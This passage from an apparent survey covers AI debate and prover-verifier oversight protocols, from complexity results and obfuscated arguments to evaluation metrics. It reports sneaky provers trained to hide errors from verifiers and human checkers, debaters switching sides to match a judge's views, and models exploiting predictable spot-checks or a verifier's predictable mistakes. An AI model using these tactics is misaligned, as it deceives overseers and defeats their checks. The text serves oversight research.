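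The table gives the main results, as set out in Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998). The class coNEXP is defined like NEXP, but with checkable proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers.

| What the players see and remember | Exact judging | Approximate judging |
|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Both see only part but remember everything | EXP | PSPACE with one round; EXP with many |
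| The "yes" player has imperfect recall; the "no" player does not | NEXP | NEXP |
| The "no" player has imperfect recall; the "yes" player does not | coNEXP | coNEXP |

Forgetting can help the judge when, for example, the "yes" player claims to have a proof too long for anyone to read. The judge can ask about only a few lines, and a player that remembers the earlier questions can invent each new line to fit the ones it has already given. Without that memory, the player's safest strategy is to answer every question from one fixed proof. The judge can then look for lines that contradict each other.

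**Exact and approximate judging.** Under exact judging, the "yes" player must be able to win at least half the time when the answer is "yes", but must win less than half the time when it is "no". These two win rates can be almost equal. Approximate judging requires a clear margin, with the player able to win at least two-thirds of the time when the answer is "yes" and at most one-third when it is "no". An operator can detect that margin by repeating the debate. The majority result of 25 independent debates would be wrong at most about 4% of the time, whereas telling a 50% win rate from one of 49.9% would take around a million debates.

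When both players remember everything but see only part of the game, one round with a clear margin is enough only for problems in PSPACE, while many rounds are enough for those in EXP. Feigenbaum concludes that whether exact and approximate judging are equally powerful seems to depend on the number of rounds.

**Fixed and randomised strategies.** All the results in the table let players choose their strategies at random. Suppose Bob secretly places a coin heads or tails up, and Alice wins by naming the side. No fixed answer wins in both cases, but Alice can win half the time by guessing at random. *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, studies players with fixed strategies. In its model, hiding some of the "no" player's messages from the "yes" player does not help a polynomial-time judge, who can still settle only problems in PSPACE. Language models usually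 generate text with some randomness, so the randomised results are the closer match.

Cross-examination resembles giving the "yes" player imperfect recall, and both lead to NEXP. A copy that has not seen the later debate is in much the same position as a player that has forgotten it. This connection is an observation rather than an established result, since Feigenbaum's survey predates AI debate and Barnes and colleagues do not mention imperfect recall in their account. The games also differ, because in AI debate the opponent asks the questions, either side may face them, and the main debater remembers everything even though its copies do not.

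### Writing out the whole computation

If an argument is short enough, a debater can commit to every detail simply by writing it all down. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed this approach for debaters with limited computing power. They call it doubly-efficient debate, because both the honest debater and the judge can do their part efficiently. The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and writes down the result of every step, including the final answer.
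2. Bob checks Alice's work and either accepts it or names one step that does not follow from the earlier results it uses.
3. The judge looks only at that step and those earlier results. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Complexity theorists also call this cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning a copy of a debater. It has the same purpose, because Alice has to commit to every step before learning which one Bob will challenge.

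Suppose Alice has drafted a contract with 5,000 clauses and written down why each is acceptable. Bob says that clause 3,112 contradicts a definition in clause 40. A lawyer acting as the judge reads those two clauses and Alice's explanation. If Bob is wrong, the lawyer does not need to search the other 4,998 clauses for a better objection, because Bob has already had the chance to make one.

A computation of this kind can include questions that only human judgement can answer, such as whether a clause is fair. The debaters predict what a person would say, and the judge asks an actual person only about the disputed step. If the full computation takes *T* steps and uses an amount of memory *S*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a debate in which

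- each honest debater needs time of order *T* log *T*;
- the judge needs time of order *S* log *T*;
- the number of human judgements is constant, however long the computation.

An honest debater that stays within this limit wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge's work stays small because it grows with log *T*. Increasing a computation from a thousand steps to a million only doubles log *T*, so the judge's time roughly doubles if the memory needed stays the same.

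Classic theorems show that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient judge of any true answer in PSPACE, but those theorems fail when the computation relies on a "black box" such as human judgement. Competition between two provers is essential because it avoids this problem.

In training, the operator pays for a few human judgements per debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using none once the trained model is in use. The operator would instead trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. This is safe only if Bob still reports the flaws it finds.

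### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by the number of bits the judge must read from the question and the transcript. They represent the computation as a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes at most

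log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

A circuit with a million gates therefore requires only about 23 bits of reading, 20 of them to find the gate.

The same trick works when the original judge has a long procedure to follow. Alice and Bob first hold their usual debate. Alice then writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob names a step he says is wrong. A new judge checks only that step. The researchers use this method to prove that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove the converse, with the qualification that the judge may use a fixed reference table for each length of question.

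If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge cannot do much better. A judge who reads at random needs at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits for a question of *n* bits. Feigenbaum describes an earlier result in which a judge reads only a constant number of bits of the debate, but that count excludes the question, and the players must encode their moves in a special way.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everyone knows, but a person or a language model does not follow a published circuit. The number of bits the judge reads is also a poor measure of human effort, because a person can read the number of a disputed step in a moment but may need days to understand the step itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and opaque judges as open problems, and nobody has shown that debates between language models need so little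 reading. The judge also leaves almost all of Alice's work unread, so a correct verdict gives little information about the steps Bob did not challenge.

### Arguments too large for either side to check

The honest debater can name an error only if it can find it. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the mistake is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

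Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks an unrelated statement A, which is equally likely to be true or false as far as either side can tell, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one claim is false, and neither debater knows which. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, producing four claims, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

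At each stage, the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error, so its chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the opponent's copies don't know where the error is either. To the judge, the argument looks much like an honest one made up of 1,024 true claims, because in both cases nearly every claim the judge checks is true and one side insists there is a mistake somewhere.

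The researchers could construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. In one case, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes was sure the distances must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, implied that water would squirt further from one pipe, and Barnes could not find the flaw in it.

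The problem greatly reduces what debate can achieve in theory. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only answers in MA, the complexity class in which the judge checks a complete written proof. An expert can also have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable to break the reasons into steps a layperson could check.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem when Alice can write out the whole computation and Bob can repeat it, because Bob can compare the two versions and point to the first difference. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that breaking an argument into steps simple enough for people to judge may produce too many steps to write down, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, so the problem returns.

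### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a solution that does not require anyone to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

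In the logic example, Bob can say that each of the 1,024 claims has about a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so Alice has no good way to show that any of these figures is wrong. Yet a small doubt about each claim is enough to reject a conclusion that needs all of them. If a thousand independent claims each have a 99.9% chance of being true, there is only about a 37% chance that they all are.

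A dishonest Bob could use the same method against an honest argument. If all thousand claims are true and the conclusion depends on every one of them, Bob can still give each a 99.9% chance of being true, and Alice may be unable to prove that the figure should be higher. The theorem therefore applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For those arguments, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

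The stability condition excludes many long chains of reasoning. Alice would need a more stable argument, for example one with several independent reasons for the conclusion. The proof also only shows that an efficient estimator exists, and training might not produce it.

### Unstable incentives

Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A dishonest debater wants its opponent to be unsure what it means, but its copies have to agree. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, and a team loses if its members make different moves. Teammates cannot agree on a move in secret. If both always play rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. If each chooses at random, they make the same move only a third of the time.

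The team thinks that its version of cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. During training, a debater might therefore keep switching between tricks instead of becoming more honest. An honest debater has less reason to be unpredictable, and its copies can agree by telling the truth. But this helps only if honest debaters usually win, which may not be true early in training. Good strategies can also be hard to compute, since Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that solving a two-player zero-sum game becomes NP-hard once even one player has imperfect recall, meaning that the player forgets things it knew earlier.

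The judge's instructions may cause a related problem. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest, so a proven lie decides the debate. This works well when the assumption is true, but early in training both debaters will probably say false things. If the judge rewards only perfect honesty, a debater gains nothing by lying a little less. One reader replied that the debater who tells more obvious lies will usually be caught first, which would favour the more honest side. This holds only if the judge does not decide the debate over a trivial mistake.

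### When cross-examination makes decisions worse

Economists have also found reasons for caution. Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, model two opposed parties who spend resources acquiring information and then choose what to disclose to a decision maker. Each party may cross-examine the other to persuade the decision maker that its opponent is hiding something. In this model, cross-examination leads to worse decisions. It gives each side less reason to gather evidence, and it discredits true reports too often.

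An earlier version, Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial Persuasion with Cross-Examination*, helps explain the first effect. Cross-examination makes it easier for the decision maker to tell when a party has withheld evidence. But a party that cannot present its evidence selectively has less to gain from collecting it, and it can attack its opponent's report instead of doing its own research.

The earlier example with two advocates illustrates the trade-off. Each had a 60% chance of holding a decisive document, they did not have to share documents, and the judge was wrong 20% of the time. Suppose questioning exposes half of the documents a side tries to hide and never casts doubt on an honest one. If the advocates search as hard as before, the error rate falls to 14%. But if they search less, and each side's chance of holding the document drops below about 48%, the judge is wrong more often than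 without questioning.

Fluet and Lanzi's model is about hidden evidence, whereas Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguous language. If the operator of an AI debate already gives both sides every source and test result, neither can hide much, and the operator can reward research separately. But a debater can still make the truth look false by asking a confusing question or quoting only the worst of several answers.

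Fluet and Lanzi also consider re-examination, in which a party's own advocate questions it again after the cross-examination. This gives the decision maker more information but improves decisions only in some cases, depending on how the questioning trades one type of error against the other. In an AI debate, the questioned side could be allowed to ask the same copy a follow-up question and show the judge the reply.

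Another option is to filter the questions. *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* describes a proposal for sexual assault hearings at US colleges in which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the ones most likely to clarify the case. In an AI debate, a separate model could screen the questions and reject any that are irrelevant or that an honest debater could reasonably answer in more than one way.

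## Deciding what a prover and its verifier may know about each other

Cross-examining a copy is useful partly because the copy doesn't know how the questioner will use its answer. A verifier that questions a single prover can get a similar advantage by keeping a random choice secret. In one classic test, the verifier can catch a lie only because the prover doesn't know that choice.

### A test that depends on a secret

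A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs have the same structure by giving the renaming, but it has no equally simple proof that they differ. Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, describe a way to test a claim that they differ.

The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, randomly renames its points and sends the result to the prover. The prover has to say which graph it came from. If the structures differ, the renamed graph matches only one of the originals, and a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If the structures are the same, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. It passes one round half the time and ten rounds in a row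 with probability 1/1,024.

If the prover can see the coin toss and the renaming, it can name the graph the verifier picked and pass every round, whatever the graphs look like. The prover can know everything else about the test, including both graphs, how the verifier chooses between them and what counts as a pass.

In 1986 Goldwasser and Sipser proved that a verifier does not need to keep its random choices secret from the prover. Any interactive proof that hides these choices has an equivalent in which the prover sees them all, with at most a fixed number of extra rounds, as Arnon and Rothblum explain in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*.

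For the graphs, the public version replaces guessing with counting. Suppose each graph has six points and no symmetries, so it has 720 different renamed versions. The two graphs have 1,440 renamed versions between them if their structures differ, but only 720 if their structures are the same. The verifier openly picks a random rule that gives every possible graph a number from 1 to 4,096, then openly picks one of those numbers. To pass, the prover must produce a renamed version of either original that has this number. It can do so about 30% of the time with 1,440 candidates and about 16% of the time with 720, so a few hundred rounds are enough to tell the two cases apart. Seeing the verifier's choices doesn't help a dishonest prover, because it cannot increase the number of renamed versions.

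The public version gives an honest prover much more work, because it has to search for a graph with the right number. With 20 points instead of six, there are about five billion billion renamed graphs to search. Arnon and Rothblum show that if one-way functions exist, no general conversion that treats the original proof as a black box can keep the honest prover efficient. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The result has exceptions, such as proofs in which the verifier makes very few random choices.

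AI provers have limited computing power, so hiding a random choice is usually better. Often the operator has to hide it only until the prover has committed to an answer. A company that asks a model to audit 1,000 invoices can announce that it will recheck 20 of them, as long as it draws the 20 after the model has submitted its work. The draw should also be unpredictable, because a model that can guess which invoices the company will check needs to be careful only with those.

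### Which player commits first

In the graph test, the verifier starts with a fixed method. When developers train both players, neither starts with one, and the designer must decide which player settles on a strategy first. A strategy is a rule for handling any problem, such as "send the coordinates of the plus sign" or "answer yes only if there is a plus sign at those coordinates".

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their prover-verifier game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn which problem they face. They call a proof method reliable if a good prover can get the verifier to accept every true "yes" and no prover can get it to accept a false one.

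| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem (two versions) | Every equilibrium is a reliable proof method |
| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Reliable methods are equilibria, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the problem | The prover does best by revealing nothing |
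| Verifier sees the problem before committing (four versions) | The verifier adopts the rule "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that problem, and learns nothing about proofs |

When the prover commits first, the game can reward useless proofs. The prover's score is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half of all problems have the answer "yes". If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier always assigns 50%, and the prover scores −0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90% on half of the problems and 10% on the other half, the prover's average score falls to −1.20. A verifier that moves second will make the best use of whatever it receives, so the prover scores higher by sending messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation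 that people can no longer tell what is true.

When the verifier commits first, it can choose a demanding rule, knowing that the prover will adapt to it. If the verifier says "yes" only when it finds a plus sign at the coordinates it receives, the prover's best reply is to send the coordinates of a plus sign whenever one exists. The prover may know the whole rule, because a sound rule doesn't depend on secrecy and an honest prover needs to know what the verifier will accept.

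Real verifiers are rarely sound, and a prover with access to a verifier's faulty rule can exploit the fault. Anil and colleagues tested this by freezing their trained verifier and optimising messages purely to convince it. Their verifier remained robust, but verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, presumably because training had never required them to check anything.

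The theory rests on narrow assumptions. Hammond and Adam-Day show that equilibria can stop corresponding to reliable proofs once the players have a wider choice of strategies. Even when a good equilibrium exists, training may not reach it.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues used the verifier-first order in 2024 to train their helpful and sneaky provers. They did not tell the verifier which kind of prover had written a solution, because it could then have judged the role and ignored the mathematics. Each round of training had three steps:

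1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original model and all earlier provers.
2. They trained a fresh prover against that verifier, in both roles.
3. They added the new prover's solutions to the collection for the next verifier.

The prover and verifier trained on separate halves of the problems, and nothing carried over between rounds except the collection of solutions.

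Withholding the prover's role from the verifier did not fully hide it. Helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so any difference in writing style indicated whether a solution was likely to be correct. By the end of the first round, a tiny classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues think that a verifier trained on such examples learns to recognise the style. With their preferred reward, the difference faded, and by the last round the classifier did no better than chance. With another reward, which put playing the assigned role ahead of being convincing, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The same check is worth running whenever a debater's role is hidden from a judge, since a simple classifier takes little compute to train.

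Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked with verifiers that used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these produced weak provers that wrote poor explanations, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, a prover can predict its verifier's mistakes without anyone disclosing them, which is a reason not to use the same model for both.

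The researchers also tested whether the solutions were easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected almost 16,000 judgments. When a model was trained only to reach correct answers, its solutions became long and largely unintelligible, and the contractors checked them more slowly and less accurately. They checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct.

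In a pilot, sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. The ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected this result. Still, the method produces a model that is good at hiding errors from people, which a developer has to keep under control.

The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics that no longer challenges leading models, so its exact size ratios are unlikely to carry over. It also required a known correct answer to every training problem, which limits the method's use for oversight, where nobody may know the answer.

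### Choosing who can read which channel

Kirchner's verifier could not ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day's message channels let researchers compare this arrangement with others by changing who can read each channel. Members of a channel cannot tell which of the others wrote a message. Two provers in the same channel can respond to each other, while giving each a separate channel to the verifier stops them from coordinating their answers.

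Hammond and Adam-Day trained models to decide whether a Python program met its specification. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The table compares four arrangements against a verifier that trained and worked alone.

| Arrangement | What it can settle in theory | Improvement over the verifier alone |
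|---|---|---|
| One prover sends one message | NP | Small |
| Two provers debate | PSPACE | Small |
| Verifier questions one prover | PSPACE | About 11% |
| Verifier questions two provers separately | NEXP | About 11% |

The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. These cases matter because an attacker would look for them. Most arrangements reduced their number, and questioning two provers separately reduced it most.

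The 11% figure partly reflects a flaw in the training. The models learned only from exchanges that ended in a correct verdict, and this made the lone verifier, which already tended to reject programs, even less likely to approve them. When the researchers sometimes replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one, the lone verifier became much more accurate on average, while the effect on the other arrangements was small and mixed. The change also reduced persistent errors in every arrangement, especially debate. So the experiment gives better evidence that interaction prevents persistent errors than that it raises average accuracy.

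A simpler task shows when questions matter. Small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure, and only letting the verifier question a single prover helped. A verifier can solve this task by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other, which it can't do if it may only listen. In principle a verifier with two provers could use the same method, but the researchers found that a second prover made it harder to learn.

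Channels also determine how much the verifier learns from the prover. A company may want to prove that its model's answer is right without revealing enough for a competitor to copy the model. A proof is "zero-knowledge" if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. The graph test achieves this when the verifier follows the rules, because the prover only says which graph the verifier picked, which the verifier already knows. A verifier that breaks the rules could send a third graph and find out which of the original graphs it matches.

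To train provers that resist such tricks, Hammond and Adam-Day added a second verifier that tries to extract information and a simulator that tries to imitate the conversation without access to the prover. The prover loses reward when the imitation is easy to distinguish from the real conversation. In the graph experiment, less information generally leaked when the penalty was heavier.

### Separating the solver from the translator

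Training a model to be checkable makes it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Their helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could make its work readable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* implements this idea.

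The researchers trained a solver for accuracy and then froze it. A second model, the translator, read the solver's work and wrote a version for the verifier, which read only that version. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
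| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so separating the two jobs removed almost all of the loss. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single prover had to write its proof without reasoning privately first. The researchers acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

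In this design, "faithful" means only that the translation's final answer matches the solver's. The translator may reach that answer by completely different reasoning, and if the solver is wrong, the translator's job in the underlying game is to make the wrong answer convincing. A judge who reads the translation therefore learns whether there is a good argument for the answer, but may learn nothing about how the solver found it. This is enough to check a mathematical result, but not to find out whether the solver was trying to deceive anyone.

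This arrangement helps with monitoring. Because the verifier's judgment never affects the solver's training, that training doesn't reward the solver for tidying up its working for the verifier, and a developer can keep the working for separate inspection.

### Checking an answer without seeing the reasoning

A person who cannot see a model's reasoning, or cannot trust the model's account of it, has to check the answer itself to make a sound decision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, sets out when such checks are good enough. In its main example, a conference organiser asks a model for a schedule with no clashes. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions must not overlap. The organiser then repeatedly draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares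 them with the original records.

Several conditions have to hold:

- The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed throughout the review.
- Every check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.
- The person carries out each check correctly with a known minimum probability, even when the model's reply is misleading.
- An honest model gives adequate answers often enough.
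- The person has time for enough checks to reach a standard of proof set in advance.

Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim gets through one check with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person rejects the claim after any failure and accepts it once the product of these probabilities falls to the chosen error limit. The organiser also keeps a record, hidden from the model, of the requirements drawn and the evidence so far.

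The guarantee holds against any strategy the model might use, but it can require many checks. Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements, the organiser performs 98% of checks correctly, and the limit on accepting a bad schedule is 5%. A schedule with one clash passes a correct check 95% of the time, so the organiser needs 60 passes to stay within the limit. Even if the model always answers adequately, the organiser is guaranteed only about a 30% chance of completing 60 checks without a mistake, so a good schedule may well fail. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and safer. Random checks are useful when each one has a good chance of catching an error.

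Multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers, is such a case. To check that *AB* = *C*, the person draws a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, provided the model wrote *C* before it could see *r*. In the researchers' example, five of these checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 3.3%, while one full multiplication by hand with the same total effort leaves it at up to 6.2%. Those percentages depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. When the researchers halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, the 6.2% drops to 3.4% and the advantage of the random checks disappears.

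Follow-up questions complicate the guarantee because the model's answers can steer the person towards topics that are safe for the model. The proposed solution is to ask a random question with a fixed probability in each round and count only the random part as evidence. If the organiser draws from the list half the time and follows a hunch the other half, each pass provides about half as much evidence. Questions that only ask for an explanation provide none.

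The method depends on human error rates that nobody has measured yet. In the researchers' simulations, a second language model asked the questions. Answers that were not revised under questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Whether debaters should know the judge's beliefs

A human judge has opinions as well as error rates, and there is a reasonable case for telling debaters about them. An honest debater who knows that the judge has confused two drugs with similar names can correct the mistake in one sentence, though a dishonest debater could use it to mislead the judge further.

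The clearest evidence concerns debaters that choose their own side. Before the 2025 debates that tested speaking order, Carro and colleagues asked the four debating models 300 moral and other contested questions. They asked each question five times and then reworded it, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They kept only the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They then asked each model to choose a side to defend, sometimes adding a description of a judge likely to disagree with the model.

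The models nearly always defended their own view without the description, but often switched to the judge's view when they had it. They switched in consultancy as well as in debate, so competition alone does not explain the switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

This is a serious problem for any protocol in which the model picks the answer it argues for. If a judge's first impression is right 60% of the time, an adviser that always supports it leaves accuracy at 60%, so the judge gains nothing from the adviser's knowledge. The adviser probably also makes the judge more confident in the 40% of cases where that impression is wrong.

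The models also won more often when defending their own view, in both debate and consultancy. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which side the writer believed, it rated those against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. A judge therefore can't tell from how good an argument seems whether the debater believes it. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study doesn't show whether telling debaters the judge's views leads to worse verdicts.

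When the operator assigns the sides, the debaters cannot switch. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman's team, where the sides were fixed, telling AI debaters about the judge's beliefs made little difference to accuracy. So the operator should assign the sides before telling the debaters anything about the judge, and give both the same information.

It also makes sense to separate the judge's doubts about the case from facts about the judge. From a comment like "I don't see how the repair on page 240 fixes the problem on page 212", both sides learn what to address. Knowing the judge's politics, profession or past verdicts mainly helps a debater choose arguments that this judge will like. In the experiment by Michael's team, judges shared comments and their current probabilities, both of which are useful to honest debaters. But sharing a running probability carries some risk in training, because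 a debater can see which sentences moved the judge.

### Weaknesses that most judges share

Keeping a judge's profile private does nothing about weaknesses that people share. Liu and colleagues designed their October 2026 study to measure four of these: giving too much weight to early information, mistaking length for quality, overlooking faulty logic, and trusting technical language. Their detective-story debates also showed an effect of speaking order.

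For each of four stories, the researchers had a language model write one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 in all. In each altered debate, one side's arguments appealed to one of the four weaknesses. That side accused the real culprit in half of the altered debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the real culprit. The debaters had no information about the individual reader.

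The alterations moved judgments towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). If 60% of people would otherwise have picked the right suspect, a shift of that size towards the wrong side would reduce that to about 51%. The estimates for the four weaknesses ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study could not show that any mattered more than the others.

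Parts of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a live debate. The researchers selected debates that had already swayed an AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the plain version, so the opponent never answered the altered arguments. A real opponent could point out a fallacy or ask what a technical term meant. On the other hand, a debater in training can try far more variations than these researchers did, and would keep whatever worked on its judge.

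Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly said which side had used the slanted style, and 11% identified the weakness it targeted. Those who identified the side were less likely to have chosen it (48%, compared with 63% of everyone else; *p* = 0.014). Noticing the style may protect people from it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people may instead be quicker to find fault with the side they have just rejected.

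Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to objections, which has made decisions more consistent in other settings. Their data offer some support for directing judges to the evidence. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues did not assign people to either focus, so careful readers may have been more accurate for other reasons, and in some stories the physical evidence may have pointed more clearly to the culprit.

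## Testing whether a disclosure rule improves verdicts

A checklist for judges, a shared file, or a hidden random draw may help one judge and do nothing for another. A designer who has questions with known answers can use them to measure a rule's effect before relying on it.

### Changing one access right at a time

Suppose two debaters argue about whether particular bridges are safe. Each searches a large archive of inspection records and keeps what it finds. The operator is considering a new rule, under which software copies every record that one debater retrieves to the other. A fair test changes only this access right:

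1. Choose questions with known answers. Use some to refine the instructions and keep the rest for the test.
2. Hold everything else fixed, including the debaters, the judge, the word limits and the amount of private reasoning each model may do.
3. Run new debates under both rules on every test question. Adding the extra records to old transcripts would miss changes in behaviour, such as a debater searching less once its opponent gets the results.
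4. Record what the judge believes before reading anything, and then the verdict.
5. Put the same questions to a judge working alone, a judge in a consultancy and a judge who can read all the relevant records.

Khan and colleagues (2024) took several other precautions. They kept transcripts equally long by allowing each of the two debaters 150 words per argument and the lone consultant 300. On every question, they ran one consultancy for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. AI judges read each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. The researchers selected human judges by how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Selecting for accuracy would have required the known answers, which an operator doesn't have in practice.

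Recording beliefs beforehand shows whether the groups started level, which they did not in the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

Keeping the same judge is especially important. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* replaced the judge in one programming experiment with a larger model from the same family, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points on the paper's 100-point scale. The larger model was better at assessing solutions without a critic. A designer who upgrades the judge and changes the disclosure rule at the same time can't tell which change affected the verdicts.

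Consultancy is a weak baseline because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, it can induce automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. A designer should therefore add a second baseline, the version with two separate consultants used by Arnesen and colleagues, to test whether letting the sides read each other's speeches improves verdicts.

### The share of the gap closed

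A rise of five percentage points means more when the judge had only ten to gain than when it had forty. The share of the gap closed takes this into account:

share = (protocol − judge alone) / (full access − judge alone).

The numbers in this table are invented for the bridge example.

| Arrangement | Accuracy (invented) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, with only the question and answers | 55% | 0% |
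| Consultancy | 65% | 25% |
| Debate; each side keeps what it finds | 75% | 50% |
| Debate; software shares what each side finds | 80% | 62.5% |
| Judge with full access | 95% | 100% |

The new rule closes (80 − 55)/(95 − 55) = 62.5% of the gap, so sharing closes another eighth of it. By the same measure, debate closed about 60% of the gap for the AI judge in the main experiment by Khan and colleagues.

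The share is unreliable when the gap is small. If a judge scores 85% alone and 89% with full access, a two-point difference due to chance would appear to close half the gap. When nothing is hidden from the judge, the judge already has full access when working alone, so the formula divides by zero. The designer then needs another upper limit, such as an expert's accuracy. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues used a model trained on the correct answers.

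### Why a 2025 benchmark rejects plain accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score better than many debates with weak judges, although its judge checks nothing and would also believe a lying model.

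They also object to the usual baselines. A judge working alone has less information than one who reads a debate, so a higher score for debate may only show that information helps. If debate beats consultancy, that may only show that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after a model has argued for it. Let *p*(false) be the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

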